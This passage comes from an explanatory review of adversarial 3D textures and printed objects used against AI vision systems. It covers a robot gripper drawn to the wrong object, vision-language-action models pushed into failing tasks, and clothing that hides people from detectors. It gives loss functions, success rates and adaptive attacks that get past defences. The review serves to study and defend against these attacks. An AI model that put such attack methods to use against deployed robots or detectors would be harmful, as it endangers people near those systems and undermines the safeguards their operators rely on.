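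For a physical test, Li and colleagues optimised only the texture, printed it and photographed scenes by moving one camera to six positions in turn. In some examples the detector missed a car, shifted its box or added a second car. In one, the object was visible only on the right, yet the boxes in the left camera's view changed too. This can happen because the detector merges all six images into one map, so disturbed features may affect boxes elsewhere in it. The examples show that a printed object can have these effects, but Li and colleagues give no success rate. The test also can't cover moving traffic, because the six pictures were taken one after another.

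### How a robot changes its own view

A driving system records new views as the car moves, whatever the detector outputs. In a robot arm with a camera on its wrist, the model's own output moves the camera. If $\pi$ is the control model, one step of the robot's movement is

$$I_t = R(M; P_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(I_t), \qquad P_{t+1} = F(P_t, a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action and $F$ gives the camera's next position. A texture that alters one action therefore also alters every later image.

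The view changes a lot because the camera comes so close to the object. A sideways movement of 5 cm changes the viewing angle by 7° at 40 cm and by 27° at 10 cm. The view changes even with a fixed camera, since the robot turns and lifts the object after grasping it.

This feedback can help or hurt the attacker. Errors may add up until the robot can't complete the task. But if the arm turns away from the adversarial object, the object leaves the camera's view, and the control model can recover because it receives normal images again.

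### Drawing a gripper to the wrong object

*Beyond the Patch* deals with this problem by making the robot move towards the adversarial object, which keeps the object in view. The attack targets a visuomotor policy, a network that converts camera images directly into movements. The policy had learned to reach for a soup can, and the adversarial object was a mustard bottle.

The main part of the loss has one term for direction and one for distance:

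$$L_{\text{pose}} = 1 - \cos(v_{\text{hand}}, v_{\text{target}}) + 0.1\,\lVert p_{\text{adv}} - p_{\text{next}} \rVert.$$

Here $v_{\text{hand}}$ is the direction the gripper would point after the chosen action, $v_{\text{target}}$ is the direction from the gripper's next position $p_{\text{next}}$ to the adversarial object, and $p_{\text{adv}}$ is that object's position. A smaller term shifts the policy's saliency, a measure of which image regions influence its output, from the can to the bottle.

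Keeping the object in view matters far more than saliency. With the full loss, the robot failed to reach the can in 81.76% of simulated runs and went to the bottle instead in 80.36%. When the loss only pushed the actions away from the correct ones, the robot failed in 15.20% of runs and almost never went to the bottle. Without the saliency term, the robot went to the bottle only about two percentage points less often than with the full loss. All runs started from positions where the policy succeeds without the attack, so its failure rate without the attack is zero by selection.

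To compare the textures with a flat patch, the study optimised only the top surface of a thin box, using the same renderer and loss. The table shows how often each attack made the robot go to the adversarial object, and how often the robot failed to reach its goal for any reason. At a viewing angle of 0°, the camera faces the patch directly.

| Viewing angle | Patch: wrong object | 3D object: wrong object | Patch: any failure | 3D object: any failure |
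|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 10° | 73.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| 20° to 30° | 54.8% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| 40° to 50° | 31.0% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 70.0% |
| 60° to 70° | 15.0% | 40.0% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| 70° to 90° | 10.6% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 56.6% |

The patch and the textured 3D object are about equally effective when seen almost directly. As the viewing angle increases, the patch loses its effect faster because its apparent area shrinks with the cosine of the angle, to half at 60° and 17% at 80°. The 3D object also becomes less effective, even though it has texture on every side.

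The bottle's texture also worked on policies with other image networks. It drew the robot to the bottle in 71.20% of runs with ResNet-34, 59.68% with VGG-16 and 56.68% with Inception-v3, compared with 79.08% for the ResNet-18 policy used to compute it. These results show transfer between models that do the same task. Textures for objects shaped like a dog and a duck had success rates of 60.04% and 63.20%, but they were optimised separately for those shapes.

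The study then tested a printed cube and a printed cylinder on a real Fetch robot with a wrist camera. The goal was a soup can in setting A and a cube-shaped object in setting B. Each combination had 30 trials.

| Setting and object | Simulation: wrong object | Real robot: wrong object | Simulation: any failure | Real robot: any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 71.60% | 60.00% | 80.60% | 73.33% |
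| A, cylinder | 76.20% | 73.33% | 84.60% | 76.67% |
| B, cube | 72.80% | 50.00% | 83.00% | 60.00% |
| B, cylinder | 75.40% | 53.33% | 85.40% | 63.33% |

With 30 trials, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the differences between the rows may be due to chance. A real robot sometimes fails without an attack, and the study gives no failure rate for the real robot without an adversarial texture, so it is unclear how many of the failures in the "any failure" column were caused by the texture. The rate of going to the wrong object is more convincing, because the gripper had to come within 10 cm of one particular object that was not its goal.

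The attack still worked under harder conditions, but less often. In setting A, the robot went to the adversarial object in 46.67% of trials when someone moved that object during the task, and in 43.33% when other things covered 40% to 70% of it. The rate fell to 36.67% under changing light from a monitor.

### Attacking a whole movement

*Tex3D* attacks vision-language-action models, which also receive a written instruction and perform many tasks. A task can take hundreds of frames, and a texture that changes the action in one frame may do nothing in the next. With $l$ as the instruction, the untargeted attack therefore looks for the texture that maximises

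$$\sum_t w_t\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \big\lVert \pi(I^{\text{adv}}_{t,m}, l) - a^{*}_{t,m} \big\rVert_2,$$

where $I^{\text{adv}}_{t,m}$ is view $m$ of the altered object at moment $t$, and $a^{*}_{t,m}$ is the action the model would choose with the original object. The images are hybrids of a simulator's background and a differentiably rendered object. The targeted attack instead minimises the distance to chosen wrong actions that lead the gripper elsewhere.

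The weights $w_t$ favour moments when the scene changes quickly or abruptly. A separate image encoder turns each frame into features $f_t$, and the method computes

$$v_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_{t+1} - f_{t-1} \rVert_2, \qquad \alpha_t = |v_t - v_{t-1}|.$$

It rescales both to between 0 and 1, takes the larger, and gives higher values exponentially more weight. In an example movement, the frame in which the robot grasps the object counts more than four times as much as the first and last stages. This weighting raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 82.1% with equally weighted frames to 88.1%.

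The method stores the texture as vertex colours because, according to *Tex3D*, a texture image has so many values that it overfits the attacked model. Huang and colleagues made the same criticism of vertex colours when they proposed TT3D. Both views can be right if overfitting depends on how many values the attacker can set independently, since a mesh usually has far fewer vertices than its texture image has texels.

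The attacked models were π0, π0.5 and two versions of OpenVLA. The next table gives their average failure rates over four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. "Random noise" is an unoptimised pattern on the same object, and the single-frame texture is an untargeted attack optimised on only one image.

| Model | No attack | Random noise | Single-frame texture | *Tex3D*, untargeted | *Tex3D*, targeted |
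|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 69.0% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 63.5% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 52.6% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 45.4% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

The controls are good evidence that the optimised pattern causes the failures. Painting the object plain red, green, blue or yellow also had little effect, raising OpenVLA's failure rate on one group of tasks from 15.6% to at most 24.4%. The single-frame texture is surprisingly effective, perhaps because an object on a table looks similar for much of the task.

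The clean failure rates change the comparison between models. If the attack never turns a failure into a success, the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins is

$$\frac{\text{failure rate with attack} - \text{clean failure rate}}{100\% - \text{clean failure rate}}.$$

For the untargeted attack this gives 84% for OpenVLA, 75% for OpenVLA-OFT, 70% for π0 and 68% for π0.5. The attack is only slightly less effective against the newer models.

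The targeted column also counts any failure, so it doesn't show how often the gripper reached the attacker's chosen place. *Tex3D* does report that the models' actions stayed close to those the attacker chose, with the smallest average difference for OpenVLA and the largest for π0.5.

Textures also transferred between control models. The table again averages over the four groups of tasks.

| Optimised on | Tested on | Clean failure rate | Failure rate with texture |
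|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 66.7% |
| OpenVLA | π0 | 4.6% | 39.7% |
| OpenVLA | π0.5 | 2.8% | 32.1% |
| π0 | π0.5 | 2.8% | 54.8% |
| π0 | OpenVLA | 24.1% | 52.5% |
| π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42.7% |

Transfer is clearly stronger between related models. The π0 texture raised the failure rate by 28 percentage points on OpenVLA and by 38 on OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA still failed more often with the texture, but it also fails more often without it.

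The textures in these two robot studies were all optimised against robot control models. The results are strong evidence that textures can be re-optimised for robots and can transfer between similar models, but they can't show whether a texture made for a classifier, like the turtle's, would disturb a robot.

*Tex3D* also compares its textures with a flat patch from earlier research. The patch was the stronger attack in its original position, where every task failed. With the patch, the failure rate dropped to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and to 63.4% when the object turned. With the 3D texture, it stayed between 80.8% and 88.1% across changes of camera angle, object rotation and object position. A patch may therefore be the better choice for an attacker who knows exactly where the camera will be.

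The physical trials used a Franka Panda arm, a single camera and 3D-printed objects, with 100 trials per task. When the objects' positions varied, the robot failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials with the 3D texture, 40.8% to 50.8% with the flat patch, and 49.8% to 56.6% with a patch optimised using EOT. The paper's main text gives no failure rate for unaltered objects on this arm, so it's unclear how many of these failures the attacks caused. But ordinary failures should affect all three attacks about equally, so they can't easily explain why the robot failed at least 10 percentage points more often with the 3D texture than with either patch.

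## Which defences help, and how have they been tested?

Whoever runs the camera or the model can defend against adversarial textures by processing each image before the model receives it, training the model differently, or collecting more images from different camera positions. In the expression $g(R(M; P, L))$, processing adds a step between the renderer $R$ and the model $g$, training changes $g$, and collecting more images varies the camera position $P$.

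### Random changes to the input

Since a tiny zoom can undo an attack on a single image, a defender might zoom, shift or blur every image at random. This works against fragile attacks, but an EOT texture is optimised for its average effect over such changes. An attacker who knows about the defence can include its random changes in that average, but often doesn't need to. The turtle's texture was optimised for brightness factors from 0.5 to 2.0. If a defence multiplies brightness by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.25, the combined factor runs from 0.4 to 2.5, so only the extremes fall outside the texture's original range. A stronger random change would go further outside that range, but it would also make unaltered objects harder to recognise.

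*Tex3D* tested four simple input-processing defences against its robot textures: JPEG compression, added noise, median blur and reduced colour depth. The robot still failed in 86.6% to 87.3% of tasks, almost as often as without a defence. The defences probably fail because the texture consists of smooth vertex colours and the method's version of EOT already includes blur and changes in brightness and contrast. *Tex3D* reports no texture optimised against these defences, which would be a harder test for them.

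### Testing with the defence in the loop

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and optimises the texture against the defended system. If $q$ is the processing step, the untargeted attack becomes

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L\big(g(q(t(x'))),\, y\big)\right].$$

Some defences have no useful gradients, for example because they delete every region above a threshold. The attacker can then use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018. It runs the defence normally to compute the output, but computes the gradient as if the defence had left the image unchanged. The approximation is good when the processed image closely resembles the original.

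*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared defences on scanned 3D objects from 176 classes. The attacks changed a patch of each object's texture covering 20% of the object's bounding box in the front view. MIM optimises the patch for one view, while the version of *MeshAdv* used here averages over 128 sampled 3D transformations. The last three columns show attack success rates.

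| Defence | Accuracy without attack | MIM (one view) | *MeshAdv* (many views) | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.17% | 100.00% | 96.19% | 100.00% |
| JPEG compression | 83.22% | 99.50% | 94.76% | 100.00% |
| Local gradient smoothing (LGS) | 85.91% | 18.36% | 64.55% | 93.46% |
| DIFFender | 80.20% | 20.61% | 61.40% | 45.08% |
| Segment and Complete (SAC) | 88.00% | 10.30% | 10.49% | 57.01% |
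| PatchZero | 88.00% | 5.34% | 7.53% | 80.65% |
| Adversarial training (DOA) | 87.33% | 6.63% | 7.30% | 59.75% |
| Moving camera (REIN-EAD) | 88.93% | 3.21% | 4.34% | 28.96% |

LGS weakens regions where colours change abruptly. It stops most patches optimised for a single view but only about a third of those optimised for many views. SAC and PatchZero use a trained network to find the patch and then remove it, while DIFFender tries to purify the image with a diffusion model. PatchZero seems almost as effective as the moving camera until the attacker includes PatchZero in the optimisation, which raises the attack's success rate from 7.53% to 80.65%.

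The adaptive attack on DIFFender was poorly optimised, so its 45.08% success rate understates the defence's vulnerability. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary *MeshAdv* patch, which succeeds 61.40% of the time, so a proper adaptive attack should do at least as well. For the same reason, every figure in the last column is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

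### Training on attacks or viewpoints

Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training data. For textures, the full problem would be

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(M,\, y)}\left[\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[L\big(g_\theta(R(M_{x'}; P)),\, y\big)\right]\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $M_{x'}$ is the object with texture $x'$. The inner maximisation is a complete EOT attack, and its answer changes whenever the weights change. Yang and colleagues had 4,409 training objects. At 75 seconds per texture, which is what one recent method needs for a game character, a single texture for each object would take about 92 hours on one machine, and training would need new ones repeatedly.

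Some versions reduce computation by simplifying the inner problem. DOA (Defense against Occlusion Attacks) trains on flat patches, but it still took 376 GPU hours in the face-recognition experiments by Yang and colleagues, twice as long as their moving-camera defence. On 3D objects, it lowered accuracy without an attack by less than one percentage point, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 59.75% of the time.

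Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), which Ruan, Dong and colleagues proposed in 2023, searches for difficult camera positions instead of difficult textures:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(M,\, y)}\left[\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim p}\left[L\big(g_\theta(R(M; P)),\, y\big)\right]\right].$$

Here $p$ is a distribution of viewpoints, so the model trains on a range of bad views instead of the single worst one. VIAT addresses errors on unaltered objects seen from unusual angles. It could indirectly make adversarial textures less effective, because they succeed partly at views where the model was already close to an error. But the training images show only the original textures, so robustness to viewpoint changes is not evidence of robustness to altered textures.

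### A camera that gathers evidence

REIN-EAD, the moving-camera defence in the table, has two parts. A perception model $f$ combines each new image $I_t$ with a summary $b_{t-1}$ of the earlier ones, and outputs a prediction $\hat{y}_t$ and an updated summary. A policy $\pi$ then uses the summary to choose how far to rotate the camera around the object:

$$(\hat{y}_t,\, b_t) = f(I_t,\, b_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(b_t).$$

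The policy learns by trial and error from a reward for every step,

$$r_t = L(\hat{y}_{t-1}, y) - \gamma\, L(\hat{y}_t, y),$$

with $\gamma = 0.95$. If a new view reduces the loss from 2.0 to 0.5, the reward is $2.0 - 0.95 \times 0.5 = 1.525$. Added up over $H$ steps with the usual discounting, the intermediate losses cancel and leave $L(\hat{y}_0, y) - \gamma^H L(\hat{y}_H, y)$. The policy therefore gains from a step that doesn't help immediately if it leads to a better final prediction. Its predecessor, EAD, chose each move for its immediate benefit and often returned to views it had already seen.

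Yang and colleagues tested the method in three kinds of simulated environment:

- For the scanned objects, PyTorch3D renders the view, and the camera can move through 180° horizontally and from level with the object to directly above it.
- For face recognition, a generative 3D model called EG3D draws faces reconstructed from photographs. The camera can turn only about 20° to either side and 14° up or down, partly so that it can't simply hide the patch.
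- For car detection, they used both EG3D and the driving simulator CARLA, with patches covering 25% of the car's bounding box in the initial view.

In CARLA, four attacks lowered the undefended detector's average precision from 80.97% to between 28.47% and 38.87%. With REIN-EAD, which moves the camera, average precision was 83.15% without an attack and at least 81.97% with one. PatchZero did fairly well against noisy patterns, at about 75%, but dropped to 40.51% against AdvCaT because its segmentation network failed to find the camouflage-like patches. The REIN-EAD results are strong, but Yang and colleagues report no adaptive attack on the car detector and no tests with a physical camera.

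For the 3D objects, the adaptive attacker knew the perception model and the camera's range but replaced the learned policy with uniformly random movements. The patch therefore had to work over many possible camera paths instead of the one the policy would take. The adaptive attack still raised the success rate from 4.34% to 28.96%.

The face-recognition tests included two further attacks, one that tried to corrupt the summary and one that tried to make the policy keep the camera still. Neither succeeded against REIN-EAD in more than 3.06% of cases, compared with up to 8.16% for the attack that assumed random movements. Yang and colleagues also attacked the older EAD by computing gradients through all four steps of its real policy. This helped 15.79% of attacked faces avoid recognition, compared with 22.11% when the attack assumed random movements. They suggest that the gradients vanished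 or exploded, in which case the lower rate reflects a failed optimisation rather than a safer system. They did not have enough memory to run the same attack on REIN-EAD's 16 steps, so nobody has yet attacked the complete system by computing gradients through its actual policy.

### When more views help

Taking extra images is not enough by itself. The next table shows how often an attack made the face recogniser accept one person as another. In this test, EoT optimised patches over changes to flat images, while Face3DAdv optimised them over 3D viewpoints up to 15° to either side.

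| System | EoT | Face3DAdv |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Random views, combined without learning | 5.1% | 76.8% |
| Learned combination of views | 18.6% | 30.8% |
| Learned combination and camera policy (EAD) | 4.1% | 11.3% |
| REIN-EAD | 1.1% | 7.4% |

Random views almost eliminated the EoT attack but had much less effect on the attack optimised over 3D viewpoints. Other defences that randomise their inputs have the same weakness. Against Face3DAdv, learning to combine the views brought the largest improvement, 46 percentage points, and learning where to look added another 19. A defender who can't control the camera might therefore still benefit from a model that combines several images well.

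The benefit also depends on how much of the object the attacker controls. Suppose a texture misleads the model from a share $s$ of all directions. The chance that at least one of $n$ random views is free of the effect is

$$1 - s^n.$$

If a texture fools the classifier in 60% of views ($s = 0.6$), the chance that at least one of 16 random views is classified correctly is 99.97%. But Yao and colleagues' teddy bear misled its classifier in 99.94% of views, which lowers that chance to about 1%. A policy could search for the rare correct view more efficiently than random sampling, but it would also have to favour that view over 15 wrong ones that agree with each other.

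REIN-EAD's tests are closer to the easier case because the patch sits on one side of the object, so moving the camera reveals clean surface and makes the patch look narrower. In the face tests, Face3DAdv prevented recognition 13.54% of the time when the patch covered 8% of the image and 34.02% of the time when it covered 12%. A small patch can also defeat the defence if it covers the most informative part of the object. When a patch hid the face of a green doll, the model continued to classify the doll as broccoli. Yang and colleagues did not test an object whose entire surface is adversarial, where extra views should help least.

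### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, started from the same concern about size. They first tested feature norm clipping (FNC), which limits unusually large values inside the detector. Against an ordinary patch, FNC raised Faster R-CNN's average precision on people from 37.30% to at least 53.01%. FNC no longer protected the detector when they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and optimised it against FNC.

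The texture covered a shirt and trousers because a person carrying a huge board would be conspicuous. It was optimised using AdvCaT's 3D rendering method, but without AdvCaT's camouflage patterns. During optimisation, the texture was also shifted randomly across the clothes, because tailoring and body shape change where each part of the pattern ends up.

Besides FNC, they tested eight defences. LGS and SAC work as described above. NAPGuard tries to locate the patch with a box, while IDBD and Jedi look for regions with unusually high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. APE clips unusual features in suspicious regions, UDF adds a trained frame to the image, and AT is adversarial training on noise of up to 4/255 per colour value.

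The table shows how often Faster R-CNN missed two people wearing the printed clothes as they turned in front of a camera. Each column gives the results for a different set of clothes. The pattern for the last set was optimised against three detectors at once: one without a defence, one with AT and one with FNC.

| Detector tested | Clothes made against no defence | Clothes made against AT | Clothes made against three detectors |
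|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| AT | 5.47% | 76.56% | 64.84% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 98.44% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 69.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 94.53% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 87.50% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |

The AT row shows why adaptive tests matter. AT's failure rate is 5.47% against clothes made for the undefended detector, but 76.56% against clothes made for AT itself. The set made against three detectors succeeded at least 64.84% of the time against all nine defences, although it was optimised against only two of them. Its success against the other seven came from transfer alone, so clothes made specifically for one of those might do even better.

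SAC and NAPGuard have exactly the same rates as the undefended detector for every set of clothes, so they probably didn't detect the clothing as a patch. If they had, removing the pattern would also have removed most of the person. In simulation, SAC lowered average precision from 88.52% to 48.46% on people in clothes with a random, harmless pattern, presumably by removing parts of the people.

All the rates are whole multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 video frames in total. Neighbouring frames are similar and there were only two wearers, so small differences between defences mean little. Zhang and colleagues give no rates for ordinary clothes in the physical test. The low rates in the first column partly make up for this, since they show that detectors with AT, LGS or IDBD could usually find the same two people when the pattern didn't suit the defence.

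Most of the defences worked best when the wearer stood sideways, because less of the pattern was visible. From the front, the clothes made to fool three detectors succeeded more than 80% of the time against each defence. Moving the camera to the side might therefore help, even against clothing that covers most of the body. However, no test has combined these clothes with a camera that chooses its own views.

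### Textures as a defence in games

The same optimisation can also protect people from a vision model. In shooting games, some cheaters use a visual aimbot, a program that runs an object detector on the screen image and aims at any opponent it finds. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* describes AimTrap, a system that lets the game's operator use adversarial textures against these programs. The operator controls the textures and the game draws them directly, so there are no printing errors.

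AimTrap uses two kinds of texture. Camouflage on the players' characters lowers the detector's confidence, much as camouflage on a car does. Decoys on walls and other scenery make the detector report a player where there is none, while honest players should see nothing worth shooting at. If $p_1$ is the detector's highest score in the image and $p_2$ is the score of its strongest competitor elsewhere, the main part of the decoy's loss is

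$$L_{\text{rank}} = a\,\max\big(0,\; m - (p_1 - p_2)\big) + b\,(1 - p_1)^2.$$

The first term requires the decoy to outscore its competitor by a margin $m$, because an aimbot with several equally good targets may aim erratically. With $a = b = 1$, $m = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.8$, the two terms are 0.4 and 0.01, so the attack now gains most by separating the two scores. Another term keeps the size of the detected box stable as the player moves.

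In tests against a visual aimbot in a real game, the camouflage succeeded 85.1% of the time and the decoys 96.9%. The camouflage textures take 75 seconds to compute and the decoy textures 12 seconds, but the server computes them in advance, so they add almost nothing to the work of drawing each frame.

The decoys also produce evidence of cheating. After a match, AimTrap extracts each player's aiming movements near the decoys from the replay. A network trained and tested on 3,074 labelled movements classifies them as normal or abnormal, and the system flags a player who has at least $k$ abnormal ones. If honest players trigger a false alarm in a share $f$ of $n$ independent encounters, the chance of wrongly flagging one of them is

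$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} f^j (1 - f)^{n-j}.$$

For 20 encounters and $f = 1\%$, the chance of wrongly flagging an honest player is 18% if one abnormal movement is enough and 0.1% if the system requires three. The reported false-positive rate in real matches is $3.49 \times 10^{-8}$, or about one in 29 million. A rate this low was probably calculated from the formula rather than measured by counting false alarms. It would be too low if some honest players habitually aim at the same kinds of spot, because their encounters would not be independent.

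Cheaters can adapt to AimTrap, for example by training the aimbot's detector on its textures. AimTrap therefore chooses textures at random from a large pool for each match, keeps them only in the computer's memory, and deletes them afterwards. This makes the texture files harder to copy, but an aimbot already captures the screen, so its developer could record the textures as the game draws them and, with enough recordings, use them for adversarial training.
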